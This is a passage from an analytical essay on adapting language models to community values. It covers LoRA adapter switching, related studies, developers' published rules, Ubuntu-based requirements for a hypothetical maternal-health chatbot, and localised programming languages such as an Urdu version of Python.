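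Western ethics also makes exceptions for the soldier and the doctor, so these examples are not strong evidence against it. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, could approve of the doctor's lie without giving up a universal principle. Varshney's real disagreement with Western ethics is that he does not expect one principle to explain all the exceptions. Without such a principle to write into software once, developers need separate values for different kinds of situation.

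### From stories to adapters

Varshney's architecture starts with an open base model. Engineers take a community's values in their original form, perhaps an epic or a dance, and turn them into data for training a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model. Varshney prefers LoRA because full fine-tuning and human feedback cost too much for most communities, and long prompts make every request more expensive.

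An adapter adds a correction BA to a table of weights W. In the earlier example, the correction had 65,536 weights, one for every 256 in the table, so a library could store 256 such corrections in the space of one retrained table. The software can also apply several at once:

W′ = W + g₁B₁A₁ + g₂B₂A₂ + …

where each g sets an adapter's strength, and is zero for adapters not in use.

Communities would share and revise their adapters in a public library. In 2024 Varshney noted that an early proposal, LoraHub, had not become popular. Sharing has since grown. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), which describes a way to pick adapters for each query, notes that Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar site, now host large collections, but those adapters are for particular tasks, not for a community's values.

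The system also needs a structured description of the social context, covering such things as people's needs, goals, beliefs and relationships. A component that Varshney calls the orchestrator reads this description along with the user's request and chooses one or more adapters. He suggests building it with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial which option pays off in which circumstances. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler facing several machines must divide the coins between the best machine so far and others that might be better. One common rule picks the option with the highest value of

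average reward so far + c × √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of trials overall, n is the number for this option, and c controls how much the algorithm explores. Suppose that after 100 requests adapter 1 has an average rating of 0.70 from 80 trials, and adapter 2 has 0.60 from 20. With c = 1, their scores are 0.94 and 1.08, so the algorithm tries adapter 2 again. A contextual bandit makes these estimates depend on the situation, so that it can prefer one adapter in a school and another in a hospital.

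Varshney's paper reports no experiment. He writes that earlier alignment research had demonstrated such an orchestrator, but not with language models. That work used the video game Pac-Man, where a bandit algorithm switched between a way of playing that scored points and one that avoided eating the ghosts.

The step from stories to training data is the least developed part of the design, and Varshney concedes that inferring values from metaphor is an open problem. For example, an engineer could use the tale of Ekalavya to teach devotion to a teacher at any cost, or to teach that Droṇa wronged a tribal boy, and the two readings would produce adapters with opposing values. Whoever writes the training examples has to choose a reading, which turns the story back into something like an explicit instruction.

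### A daughter's question about her father's illness

In an invented example, a hospital in Chennai runs the system, and a woman writes that her father has terminal cancer. The doctors have told her but not him, and she asks whether to tell him. The library contains a family adapter, trained on stories in which children shield a parent from bad news, and a patient adapter, based on the rule that patients should hear their own diagnosis. The orchestrator receives her question with a description of her as a Tamil-speaking daughter from a Hindu family. It picks the family adapter, and the model advises her to wait and to consult her brothers.

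The description may be wrong. For example, her father may be a retired surgeon who has always said he would want to know. If the right choice depends on three facts, and the system gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it gets all three right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³), assuming the errors are independent.

The orchestrator might instead apply both adapters. Suppose one layer of the model had only two signals, one for how strongly to favour telling him and one for warmth. The family adapter adds (−2, 1) and the patient adapter adds (2, 1), for a total of (0, 2). The advice cancels out and the warmth doubles, so the daughter gets a very kind reply that doesn't answer her question. Adapters in a real model interact less neatly because each changes many layers.

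Weighting values by context can also give strange results, as Szabo and Modgil (2026) show in *Accounting for Context* for systems that combine several moral theories. In another invented example, telling the father scores 10 for its consequences and 4 for duty, while waiting scores 9 and 3, so both theories favour telling him. But the effects of telling him are hard to predict, so the system gives consequences a weight of only 0.2 when it judges that option, and 0.8 when it judges waiting. Telling him then gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, and waiting gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8, so the system recommends waiting even though both theories favour telling him. Szabo and Modgil argue that this result shows the limits of methods that ignore context, and that weighting by context is still right, but the recommendation would be difficult to explain to the family.

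The hardest problem is choosing the bandit's reward. The daughter may give the reply five stars, but her father gives no rating because he isn't using the system. The hospital may care most about complaints, and a doctor about whether the patient could consent to treatment. The bandit will optimise whichever number the engineers choose, so their choice largely settles the moral question that the design was meant to leave open. Learning by trial also means giving some families an answer that the system currently predicts will be worse.

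### What IBM built

Varshney's team described a partial implementation the same year in *Alignment Studio* (Achintalwar, Baldini and colleagues, 2024). They tuned one of IBM's Granite models to the company's Business Conduct Guidelines, a 46-page document that they broke down into 306 policies. Their system has three parts, called Framers, Instructors and Auditors.

Framers turn the document into training data. The team wrote or extracted a small number of examples and had other language models produce 100,000 more, of which about 76,000 remained for training after filtering. The team also proposes using a database of linked facts to supply what the guidelines leave out. For instance, a rule against working for a competitor is little use to a model that doesn't know who IBM's competitors are.

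Instructors fine-tune the model and can weigh competing values by importance. Auditors then look for failures by asking the tuned and untuned models the same question. In one test, an employee asks what inside information about IBM's new venture fund they may send to a brother who runs an AI start-up. The untuned model only defines inside information, while the tuned model answers "None" and explains why.

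Achintalwar and colleagues give a few such examples but no success rate, so readers cannot tell how often the tuned model breaks a policy. Their demonstration used one set of values and did not switch between adapters. They leave fables and folklore to future work.

They call their approach a method of decoloniality because it lets communities have a say in a model's behaviour. A corporate rule book is an odd test of that claim, since it is a single document of explicit commands that management imposes on staff. They also give the example of a Chinese requirement that generated content reflect core socialist values. They say they may not agree with every use they list and their own values are not universal. But a tool like this gives power to whoever deploys the model, which may be an employer or a government.

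### Adapter switching in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested most parts of Varshney's design separately. *CuMA* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to switching by culture. It turns a user's profile into a sentence, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and then into a list of numbers. A small trained component called a router combines these numbers with the model's internal signals for the question, scores eight LoRA adapters and applies the two that score highest.

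This system, with Qwen3-8B as the base model, predicted 50.6 per cent of answers to World Values Survey questions correctly, compared with 45.5 per cent for full fine-tuning and 34.9 per cent for a persona prompt. Accuracy fell to 47.1 per cent when Sun and colleagues removed the profile from the router, so the profile accounted for much of the gain over full fine-tuning. The system still reached 48.1 per cent for kinds of people absent from the training data. The researchers acknowledge that real profiles may be wrong, incomplete or private.

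The system meets few of Varshney's aims for control. Its eight adapters serve dozens of countries, and training determines what each one does. Communities did not write the adapters and could not revise or withdraw them.

Adilazuarda and colleagues trained one adapter per culture and found that a culture's own adapter was often not the best one for it. When they trained Llama only on NormAd's short everyday scenes, its general-knowledge score dropped from 45.4 to 19.6, probably because it had become worse at following instructions. When they added survey data, the score rose to 50.4. These results are also relevant to teaching through stories, although brief scenes about manners are much simpler material than an epic.

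Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, switched values for individuals instead of cultures. They trained one adapter for each of 19 values in Schwartz's scheme, the alternative to the cultural map described earlier. For each request, a language model judges how relevant every value is (0, 0.5 or 1), and the system multiplies this by the value's importance to the user:

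score = importance to the user × relevance to the request

The system then applies the two values with the highest weighted scores. If the daughter in Chennai scored 0.9 for caring, 1.2 for tradition and 0.4 for independence, and their relevance to her question were 1, 0.5 and 1, the weighted scores would be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the system would apply caring and tradition. It needs no reward signal because it uses a questionnaire instead of learning by trial and error.

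Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested Llama 3.1 8B on invented dilemmas, using the real value profiles of 152 Americans. The match in the table is a rank correlation, which is 1 when a reply stresses values in the same order as the user ranks them and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| What the model received | Match with the user's values | Logic score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
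| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Two adapters | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Two adapters and selected values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

A prompt that named the right values worked about as well as the adapters. It also raised the match from 0.064 to 0.354 on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a closed model. This weakens Varshney's claim that closed models can only be customised superficially, at least with regard to their output. Google still decides what users may change. Group labels such as age and ethnicity made almost no difference, which suggests that a description of someone's social position is a poor guide to their values, at least within the United States.

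Other language models produced the scores in the table. Human raters saw a smaller effect, with the prompt raising the presence of the chosen values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale. They also judged the logic of the most heavily personalised replies less harshly than the AI judge did, giving it a score of 3.88. Values related to power and achievement were the hardest to bring out, perhaps because they conflict with the model's usual caution and concern for others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that adapters for opposing values may partly cancel each other out.

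Some researchers avoid that problem by combining texts instead of adapters. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024), which Varshney co-wrote, describes separately trained "moral value agents" whose answers the system merges according to context. But *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) points out that merging can produce diluted or incoherent answers. Its method splits the answers of five agents into single moral claims and scores each claim against five values before combining them. In *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026), Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu report that a version with several rounds of combination beat single agents and earlier merging methods.

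All these systems assume that an agent or adapter represents the values it is labelled with. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes a similar assumption about models of whole communities as strong and difficult to test.

Bandits now work with language models, but on tasks where success is easier to define. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, used one to choose between whole models from users' feedback, and it beat existing selection methods on accuracy and cost. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, studied repeated choices among prompts and adapters for writing database queries. They measured regret, the loss compared with making the best available choice from the start:

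regret = total loss of the choices made − total loss of the best fixed choice

Choosing among prompts alone gave lower regret than choosing among prompts and adapters together, but more queries failed because the prompts-only set left out the best options. A bandit for values would also be limited to the options it was given, and could learn to choose very well from a library that contained nothing from Dalit or tribal communities.

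No published test appears to combine Varshney's main elements, a bandit that learns from feedback which community-made value adapter to apply.

### Relativism, open weights, caste and human rights

Varshney anticipates the charge of relativism, that a system which changes its morals to suit the user seems to have none of its own, and the related worry that models with few controls are dangerous. He replies that dismantling such "paternalistic arguments" is what decoloniality means, which restates his position without defending it. Sādhāraṇa-dharma would be a better answer, because common duties such as not harming others would limit what particular duties allow. But his architecture makes both common and particular values adapters, so the orchestrator could leave out the common ones. Developers could fix this by building the common duties into the base model, but someone would then have to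 decide which duties are common, and that brings back a small part of the universalism he rejects.

Open weights are risky because they let people remove a model's safeguards as well as add a community's values. Varshney links to an "uncensored" version of Llama 2 as an example of undoing a company's alignment. He responds to the concern about danger by citing a 2023 argument that open models add negligible risk to what people can already do without them. That argument was about much weaker models, and the risk needs to be reassessed for each new generation. A company could reduce the danger by keeping its weights private and running adapters that communities submit. This would allow much of the switching Varshney wants, but the company would decide which adapters to accept.

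Varshney reports the objection from critics of Hindu moral philosophy that the tolerant tradition he describes is idealised, and that Hindu society has long oppressed tribal peoples and Dalits, the groups below the caste hierarchy. He quotes a reply that caste can be separated from Hinduism today, and points out that B. R. Ambedkar, who championed Dalit rights, also offered critical readings of Hindu scripture. He condemns Hindutva, or Hindu nationalism, for using decolonial arguments to justify hostility to Muslims, and calls his own approach its antithesis.

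This does not fully answer the objection, because the design's central idea is to switch values by context, and context can include caste. Varshney's list of contexts that shape a person's duties begins with station, and texts such as the *Manusmṛti* gave people different duties according to caste and sex. An orchestrator with access to users' caste could follow viśeṣa-dharma and give a Dalit woman and a Brahmin man different advice. Preventing this would require a rule, applied to every community, about which facts the system may use.

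Such a rule would resemble a human right. Varshney criticises Anthropic for including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Claude's earlier constitution, because he regards the declaration as moral universalism and open to the charge of coloniality. When the United Nations adopted it in 1948, most of Africa was under colonial rule and had no vote. But India took part, and its delegate Hansa Mehta helped change "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. The people who most need universal rights are often minorities within a community, who may have had no say in its adapter.

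### OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules

Developers' rule books have changed since Varshney wrote. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, October version) calls human rights "paramount" and ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside the company can override the root rules, which cover such things as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. The next level contains rules that only OpenAI can change, followed by defaults that businesses or users can override, and then guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to suspend the guideline against swearing.

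This looks a little like common and particular duties, with a fixed core and room for exceptions, but OpenAI decides which rules belong in the core. When OpenAI adapts the model to a country in its own products, including ChatGPT, it may override guidelines but not higher-level rules, unless the law requires it. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models don't have to follow that restriction. The exception for legal compliance favours peoples who have a state. New Zealand's parliament could pass a law that changed ChatGPT's behaviour there, but an iwi could not.

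OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a version of ChatGPT that the company is testing for students in Estonia. It includes the local curriculum and teaching methods but still uses OpenAI's single global model. OpenAI says governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us". Varshney would probably see this as customisation within someone else's framework, since Estonia gets better representation but OpenAI keeps the model.

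Varshney underrates how much easier explicit rules are to challenge. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to know how and why an AI treats them as it does, so that they can challenge it. A Dalit user, for example, could object to a written rule about caste far more easily than to an adapter trained on epics.

Anthropic has partly moved away from bare commands. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from the model. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as an 84-page document addressed to Claude that discusses the reasons for its values. Anthropic says in *Claude new constitution* that explaining the reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. This partly answers Varshney's complaint about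 form, although the explanations are still written statements and not stories or rituals. It does not answer his complaint about who chooses the values. The document credits outside reviewers and several Claude models as contributors, but Anthropic decides what goes into it, and a community that disagrees cannot retrain Claude for itself.

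## Turning Ubuntu and other communal ethics into software requirements

A community that cannot retrain Claude can still set conditions for software that a clinic or ministry wants to use with the community's members. Engineers can act on those conditions only once someone turns them into requirements, which are testable statements of what a system must do. For example, "tell no relative about a consultation unless the patient has named that relative" is a requirement, but "respect the family" is too vague to test. Communal ethics start from what people owe one another as members of a group, and most writing about them in AI offers only principles as general as "respect the family."

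### What Ubuntu asks of a person

The Zulu saying *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* (a person is a person through other persons) sums up Ubuntu. It is partly a description, since nobody learns to speak or reason alone, and partly a moral demand. Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, explains Ubuntu as the view that people become fully persons through good relations with others, and must actively seek harmony with their community rather than just leave their neighbours in peace.

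Philosophers of African thought disagree about how the individual relates to the community. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti argued that personhood is something people can fail to achieve, and that the community comes before the individual. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, thought this left too little room for individual rights and defended a moderate version, in which the community shapes people but they can still question it and refuse its demands. Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, grounds human dignity in the capacity to share a way of life with others and care about their good. These differences matter in a clinic, where Menkiti's view seems to give a family a strong claim to know about a pregnancy, while Gyekye's lets the woman refuse to tell them.

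Others doubt that Ubuntu can guide modern life at all. Yilma cites Matolino and Kwindingwi, who argue that industrialisation has displaced the way of life in which Ubuntu made sense, and Louw, who notes how rarely people practise its ideals amid conflict and corruption. Yilma adds that the word can mean an ideology, an ethic or a philosophy, that Ubuntu comes from only one part of a continent of 55 countries, and that it doesn't specify what a developer should build.

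Yilma also examined the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's reflected similar values, and it did not name Ubuntu. This is weak evidence against the ethic, because few people would expect to find Ubuntu in Egypt or Mauritius, and governments leave out plenty of usable ideas. He also notes that South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned Ubuntu and the present one does not. But several Constitutional Court judges drew on it in 1995 when the court abolished the death penalty, so it can at least help to decide a hard case.

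### Mhlambi's case for relational personhood

The computer scientist Sabelo Mhlambi made the best-known case for applying Ubuntu to AI in *From Rationality to Relationality*. He argues that AI has depended on a traditional Western view in which rationality makes someone a person. That view has a colonial history, because Europeans who judged Africans incapable of reason could treat them as less than human. Mhlambi instead bases personhood on relationships. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short summary of the paper, also titled *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), he concludes that the harms of AI, especially those of automated decisions, are violations of relational personhood.

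In a hypothetical case, a bank's program refuses a market trader a loan. The usual review would check whether the prediction was accurate and whether the program treated similar applicants alike. A reviewer who followed Mhlambi would also check how the refusal affected the savings club that had vouched for her, and whether she could discuss the decision with someone responsible for it.

Mhlambi says in the Berkman Klein Center's *Q&A* (2020) that a process that seeks fairness and consensus is "always going to be slow", and that this is fine.

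### Six principles from fifty documents

While Mhlambi works from one tradition, *African Data Ethics* (Barrett, Okolo and colleagues, 2025) draws on many, including the Akan philosophy of Ghana and *ujamaa*, the Swahili idea of familyhood. Barrett began with an anthology of African philosophy, searched academic databases, and followed up references and colleagues' suggestions until she had 50 documents. She marked passages that expressed an African ethical principle relevant to data work, first in six documents and then in the rest, and grouped the results into themes. This produced 19 minor principles under six major ones.

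| Major principle | One practice that follows from it |
|---|---|
| Challenge power asymmetries | Set up agencies to handle citizens' doubts about new technology |
| Assert data self-determination | Use data trusts and community management of data |
| Invest in local data institutions and infrastructure | Train people who work outside universities and formal firms |
| Use communalist practices | Consult intended users routinely and build in their views |
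| Centre communities on the margins | Build for the needs of remote areas, such as farming and health care |
| Uphold the common good | Appraise imported technology before using it |

The first principle applies to African governments as well as foreign companies. The documents criticise internet shutdowns, and digital identity schemes that make people choose between privacy and public services.

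Barrett and colleagues then checked which of their 19 minor principles appeared in seven other frameworks. These came from intersectional feminists, Western technology powers, policymakers in powerful countries, Indigenous peoples of North America, Central Asian and Muslim data scientists, and Black American data scientists. No framework covered more than 13 of the 19 principles (68 per cent), and none covered remote and rural communities. All seven covered both the common good and consensus with the community, though Barrett and colleagues found that these frameworks discussed the common good more abstractly than their own did and said less about repairing harm.

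The comparison scores the other frameworks only against the African one, which would score 100 per cent by construction. The others get no credit for concerns that it lacks. A fair test would also score the African framework against, say, the Muslim one. Barrett did the coding alone, and she and her co-authors, all based at American institutions, have not yet asked African practitioners whether the framework is usable.

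Many of the recommended practices are also policies for governments or funders rather than instructions for engineers. Barrett and colleagues reply that writing a framework is a practical step, because data scientists need a moral vision before they can make technical decisions. That seems right, but data scientists still have to make those decisions.

### From values to requirements in a maternal-health chatbot

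The closest real case in *African Data Ethics* is a chatbot that gave Rwandans COVID-19 advice in Kinyarwanda. The government developed it with GIZ, the German state's development agency, which Barrett and colleagues mistakenly call a technology company. The software was open source, used Rwandan medical databases, and came with help to build local capacity. Barrett and colleagues praise the partnership but don't report what control users had over their messages.

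The chatbot below is a hypothetical example. It answers questions about pregnancy for 1,200 women in 12 rural villages, and its developers want to use the women's messages to improve it. Four communal values lead to four requirements, each implemented in several parts of the software. These parts include the data schema, which lists the fields in each record, and the access rules, which determine who may see or use those fields.

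| Requirement | Data schema | Access rule | Test before release | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group consent | Separate fields for the woman's consent and the village's, each with a purpose and an expiry date | Training needs both | Try to train on records that lack one of them | No release if any such record gets through |
| Shared benefit | A log of which villages' data trained each version | Outside firms get access only on agreed terms | Score answers separately for each village | The worst-served village must pass |
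| Community withdrawal | A village code on every training copy | A withdrawn village's copies are locked at once | Rehearse a withdrawal and search for leftovers | No release until the rehearsal succeeds |
| Family involvement | A list of helpers the woman has chosen, by topic | Relatives see nothing by default | Have testers pose as relatives | No release after any leak |

**Group consent** matters here because a woman's message, like an elder's recording, can reveal things about other people, such as her sister's illness or her husband's HIV status. An opinion piece from the United Nations (2026) similarly wants AI policy for Indigenous peoples to settle who stores data, who benefits and who can refuse. The rule for any use is

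allowed = woman agrees AND village agrees

If the software required consent from either the woman or the village leaders, instead of both, the leaders could share the data of a woman who had refused. Even when both must consent, the leaders can stop her from contributing to research on the complication that killed her sister. The village code is also a privacy risk. Each village has about 100 users, and five age bands and nine months of pregnancy make 45 combinations, so a record that includes village, age band and month of pregnancy matches only about two women. The developers should store the village code separately and remove it before researchers see the data.

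Someone also has to consent on the village's behalf. In the consensus tradition that Barrett and colleagues describe, elders talk until everyone agrees, and the decision must fit the common good and each party's own morals. Barrett and colleagues also recommend recording dissent, which would need another field in the schema. A meeting of elders that left out the women who use this chatbot would be a poor source of consent.

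**Shared benefit** requires the chatbot to work well enough for every group of users, not just on average. Suppose three groups of villages make up 60, 30 and 10 per cent of users, and the chatbot answers 92, 90 and 70 per cent of their questions correctly. The average of 89.2 per cent would pass a threshold of 85 per cent, but the smallest group's result would fail, perhaps because its dialect differs, even though its messages helped to train the system. To show that they are treating people fairly, the developers need more personal data. They would have to record where each user lives to compare the groups, and follow women's medical histories to prove that the chatbot improves health.

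**Community withdrawal** is difficult once a model has learned from the data. The developers could train a separate LoRA adapter for each village and delete it on request, if they had kept that village's messages out of the base model. Each adapter would have only about 100 women's messages to learn from. A woman must also be able to withdraw her own messages without the village's permission. Clinics may have to keep medical records by law, so the right to withdraw should cover only the training copies. By 2024, 38 of the African Union's 55 member states had data protection laws, but these mainly give rights to individuals, so the village would probably need a contract.

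**Family involvement** creates the sharpest conflict. A husband or mother-in-law may pay for transport to the clinic, and many families share a phone, so a chatbot that ignored relatives would be less useful. But a chatbot that told relatives about a woman's contraception or miscarriage could expose her to violence.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, offer a way to find such conflicts before anyone builds the system. They express human values as goals, turn the goals into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements, and let software check those for contradictions. They tried this on a network of medical body sensors. For the chatbot, two such requirements might be:

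- When a user reports heavy bleeding, alert her chosen helper.
- When a user marks a topic as private, tell nobody about it.

Both rules apply when a woman reports heavy bleeding after a miscarriage she has kept secret. A checker can flag the conflict, but people have to resolve it. They might add an exception so that the chatbot urges her to call the clinic and asks her permission before contacting anyone.

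Testing can also miss rare leaks. If testers pose as a curious husband 300 times, a chatbot that leaks 1 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial (0.99³⁰⁰).

### What West African developers can decide

Developers can apply requirements like these only if their clients and funders let them. Abraham, Sutanto and colleagues, in *AI Ethical Challenges*, interviewed 45 West African developers, many of whom said they had little say. One said, "We always use their APIs, datasets, and ethics checklists." Another said that land conflicts and market fraud did not fit foreign frameworks, but that projects that ignored those frameworks got no funding. A third described calls for proposals in which the funder had already chosen the solution, such as facial recognition.

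Local clients imposed limits too. Some asked for copies of Google's products, and others trusted foreigners more than Nigerians with their data. One developer had worked with an app meant to detect depression from speech, but its indicators failed because people there express distress differently. That team would have needed local clinical data, which consulting people about their values could not have supplied.

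Abraham and colleagues assigned 380 interview passages to topics. Only 11 were about restrictions from external ethical frameworks, compared with 22 about foreign control of data and technology and 26 about unfair treatment and political resistance to change. These counts partly reflect what the interviewers asked, but they suggest that a better list of African principles would not address most of these developers' complaints.

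The study is only indirect evidence about communal ethics, because Abraham and colleagues define ethics through individual rights such as autonomy and self-ownership, and their findings do not mention Ubuntu. Thirty of the 45 developers came through Google's developer groups, which they acknowledge may have skewed the sample towards people who work with American platforms. One statement attributed to a developer, about "the othering of the local developer", also sounds more like the study's postcolonial theory than something said in an interview.

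### Guardianship and balance in environmental AI

In *Incorporating indigenous knowledge systems into AI governance*, Ray and Ray (2026) attempt a similar translation of kaitiakitanga and hózhó. Kaitiakitanga is the Māori principle of guardianship behind Te Hiku's licence. Hózhó is a Navajo idea of harmony and balance that covers physical, mental, spiritual and social well-being.

*Incorporating Indigenous Knowledge Systems into AI Governance* (Ray, 2024) lists mechanisms for each stage of a project. Before it starts, Indigenous-led bodies would oversee the data and communities would consent collectively. Community review boards would test the algorithms, and an impact assessment would come before deployment. Afterwards, communities would monitor the system, and Indigenous-led tribunals could order redress. Ray concedes that collective ownership may clash with individual privacy, and leaves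 the solution to dialogue.

The most distinctive proposal concerns model size. Mongabay's *In AI race, Indigenous values could guide environmental issues, researchers suggest* (2026) reports Ray and Ray's view that Indigenous values give grounds to ask whether a model's scale is worth the environmental harm it causes. As a requirement, this might mean that a team monitoring a river must use the smallest model that meets the accuracy the river's guardians want, rather than a larger one that is more accurate.

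Other proposals are harder to put into code. Ray suggests that water-management models should account for *mauri*, or life force, as well as the water's chemistry. The Māori engineer Kepa Morgan had already developed a method in which people score a project's effect on mauri from −2 to 2. A program can store the score, but what the score means depends on who gave it and how well they know the river.

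Nicole Horseherder, a Navajo environmental activist, told Mongabay that she could not see how knowledge built up over thousands of years could be translated into such a technology. She also said that Navajo people in deserts and river valleys have their own local knowledge, so even "Navajo values" may be too broad for a requirement. Taiuru, the Māori data scholar, objected to comparing kaitiakitanga and hózhó as if they were equivalent. He called this an expression of colonialism because it loses what is specific to each. He also criticised non-Indigenous developers for writing ethical frameworks about Indigenous data.

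Ray and Ray accept that their mechanisms remain theoretical until the communities have tested, criticised or refined them. The 2024 version draws on published literature and reports no consultation with Māori or Navajo people, so it does not follow the process it recommends.

### Whether Ubuntu changes the analysis

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), a blog post republished by the University of Cape Town's Ethics Lab in September 2025, criticises a pattern in writing on Ubuntu and AI. An author describes a familiar problem, such as bias or data extraction, introduces Ubuntu as the alternative, and praises care and solidarity without showing that Ubuntu would lead to a different decision.

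Suppose all 1,200 women agree to let a drug company use their chatbot messages. Under an ordinary consent rule, the company may go ahead. Under group consent, it must also ask the villages, because the messages describe relatives who have not consented, and the villages could later withdraw. The shared-benefit requirement would oblige the company to give something back, which an ordinary fairness audit would not, although such an audit might also test each village separately. The family requirement changes little, since any careful privacy design would let a patient choose whom to tell.

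Communal ethics therefore changes some decisions, but Ubuntu is not the only possible basis for them. The CARE principles could also support group consent, and Afrika Techno Policy itself says that feminist ethics, like Ubuntu, can turn privacy from an individual's control over data into a shared responsibility.

The post makes other exceptions to its complaint. It credits Mensah and van Wynsberghe with using African feminist ethics to criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu, and with treating environmental damage as a breach of duties to ancestors and future generations, though it finds that they say little about procedure. *African Data Ethics* describes BACE, a Ghanaian company that collected images of local faces so that its identity checks would recognise Black users. This addresses the usual complaint about bias, but Barrett and colleagues also ask whether local people were comfortable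 with the product at all, which an accuracy test would not show.

The best reply to the complaint is that an ethic can be useful without being unique. "Fairness" is also vague, and computer scientists have several formal definitions of it that can contradict one another, yet few people conclude that it has no place in software. Fairness has simply received far more technical work than Ubuntu. Tech Policy Press' *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework* adds that governance has to deal with power and participation and cannot be reduced to risk checklists. On that view, Ubuntu would mainly affect who helps write the requirements.

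This reply answers the charge of emptiness better than it answers Yilma's charge of vagueness. A team that followed Menkiti might let a husband see his wife's messages unless she objected, while a team that followed Gyekye would show him nothing until she agreed. Both teams could truthfully say their chatbot was based on African communal ethics, so the specification would have to state which reading it used.

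## Programming and teaching in local languages and cultures

A chatbot based on any interpretation of Ubuntu will almost certainly run on code with English keywords. People who don't read English therefore have to learn some of it before or while they learn to program. Some researchers have responded by translating programming languages or designing new ones. Others have tried to change how teachers present programming.

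### Where English enters a program

The most visible English in a program is its keywords, such as `if`, `else` and `while`. Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, has only about 35, so a learner could memorise them as symbols without knowing their English meanings.

Programmers also depend on libraries, collections of ready-made code. Library functions mostly have English names, and there are far too many to memorise. *EmbeddedKittens* (2026), a study of software tools for the children's language Scratch, points out that learners from other countries have to grasp new concepts through these unfamiliar words. Most documentation is also in English, as are the messages that appear when a program fails. These messages confuse most beginners, and Becker (2019) argues that having them in English probably makes them even harder for people who speak another language.

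*A Framework for the Localization of Programming Languages* (Swidan and Hermans, 2023) cites a study in which 71 per cent of Libyan students named error messages as a major problem in learning to program, compared with 2 per cent of Australian students. Language likely explains a good part of such a large gap, though the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

Swidan and Hermans identify 12 aspects of a programming language that its designers could localise. English speakers would easily overlook some of them:

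- **Word order.** The line `if x == 5` reads like an English sentence. German would put the verb last ("wenn x 5 ist"), and Turkish puts its word for "while" after the condition.
- **Digits.** A learner can type digits from another numeral system into a Scratch block, but the block then does nothing, and no error message explains why.
- **Punctuation.** Chinese brackets look almost the same as the ones Python accepts, but Python rejects them.
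- **Grammar.** Arabic nouns have a gender, so the right word for "is" depends on the name of the variable before it.

Ordinary machine translation can't reliably translate code. *Human Languages in Source Code* (2019) explains that it would confuse commands with names the programmer made up, and would miss words that programmers run together, as in `getElementAt`. It might also translate the same name differently on two lines, which would break the program.

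### An Urdu version of Python

Bazaz and Beg (2025), in *A Multilingual Python Programming Language*, avoid these problems by translating only a fixed list of words. Their system, UniversalPython, is a transpiler, a program that turns source code in one language into source code in another. In Latin letters instead of Urdu script, a learner might write:

```
kuchh = ۲
agar kuchh == ۲:
    likho("salaam")
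```

UniversalPython turns this into standard Python:

```
khchh = 2
if khchh == 2:
    print("salaam")
```

UniversalPython looks up each word in a dictionary file and replaces *agar* with `if` and *likho* ("write") with `print`. It converts the Urdu digits and spells the variable name, which means "something", in Latin letters. It does not change comments or text in quotation marks. Python then runs the result. If Python returns an error, UniversalPython translates the keywords in the message back into Urdu but leaves the rest in English.

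Adding another language requires only another dictionary. Bazaz and Beg also made Chinese and Hindi versions, and they converted an Urdu program to Hindi by first converting it to English.

Bazaz and Beg tested the system on 110 simple mathematical programs, which they converted from English to Urdu and back. Of these, 108 still gave the right output. The other two failed because the Urdu dictionary did not distinguish `is` from `==`. In Python, `==` tests whether two values are equal, while `is` tests whether they are the same object in memory, so each needs its own Urdu word. Bazaz and Beg mistakenly write that the two serve the same purpose.

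They also report that some functions ran faster through UniversalPython, including one that took 0.06 seconds instead of 0.41. The system can't really be the cause, because it adds a step before running the program in the same Python. The necessary files may already have been in memory for the second run.

Replacing words one at a time has limits. Urdu needs two words for `elif` (short for "else if"), and the system can't handle a keyword with a space in it. The sentence structure also remains English.

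In May 2022 Bazaz and Beg asked participants in a coding competition at a Pakistani university, aged 13 to 28, to use the Urdu version of Python. Many were reluctant at first, but more than 80 per cent submitted solutions. Some liked it, particularly those from remote areas, while others were more comfortable with ordinary Python. All the participants already knew some Python and there was no comparison group, so the event does not show whether Urdu keywords help people learn.

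### Hedy's levels and Cree#'s rivers

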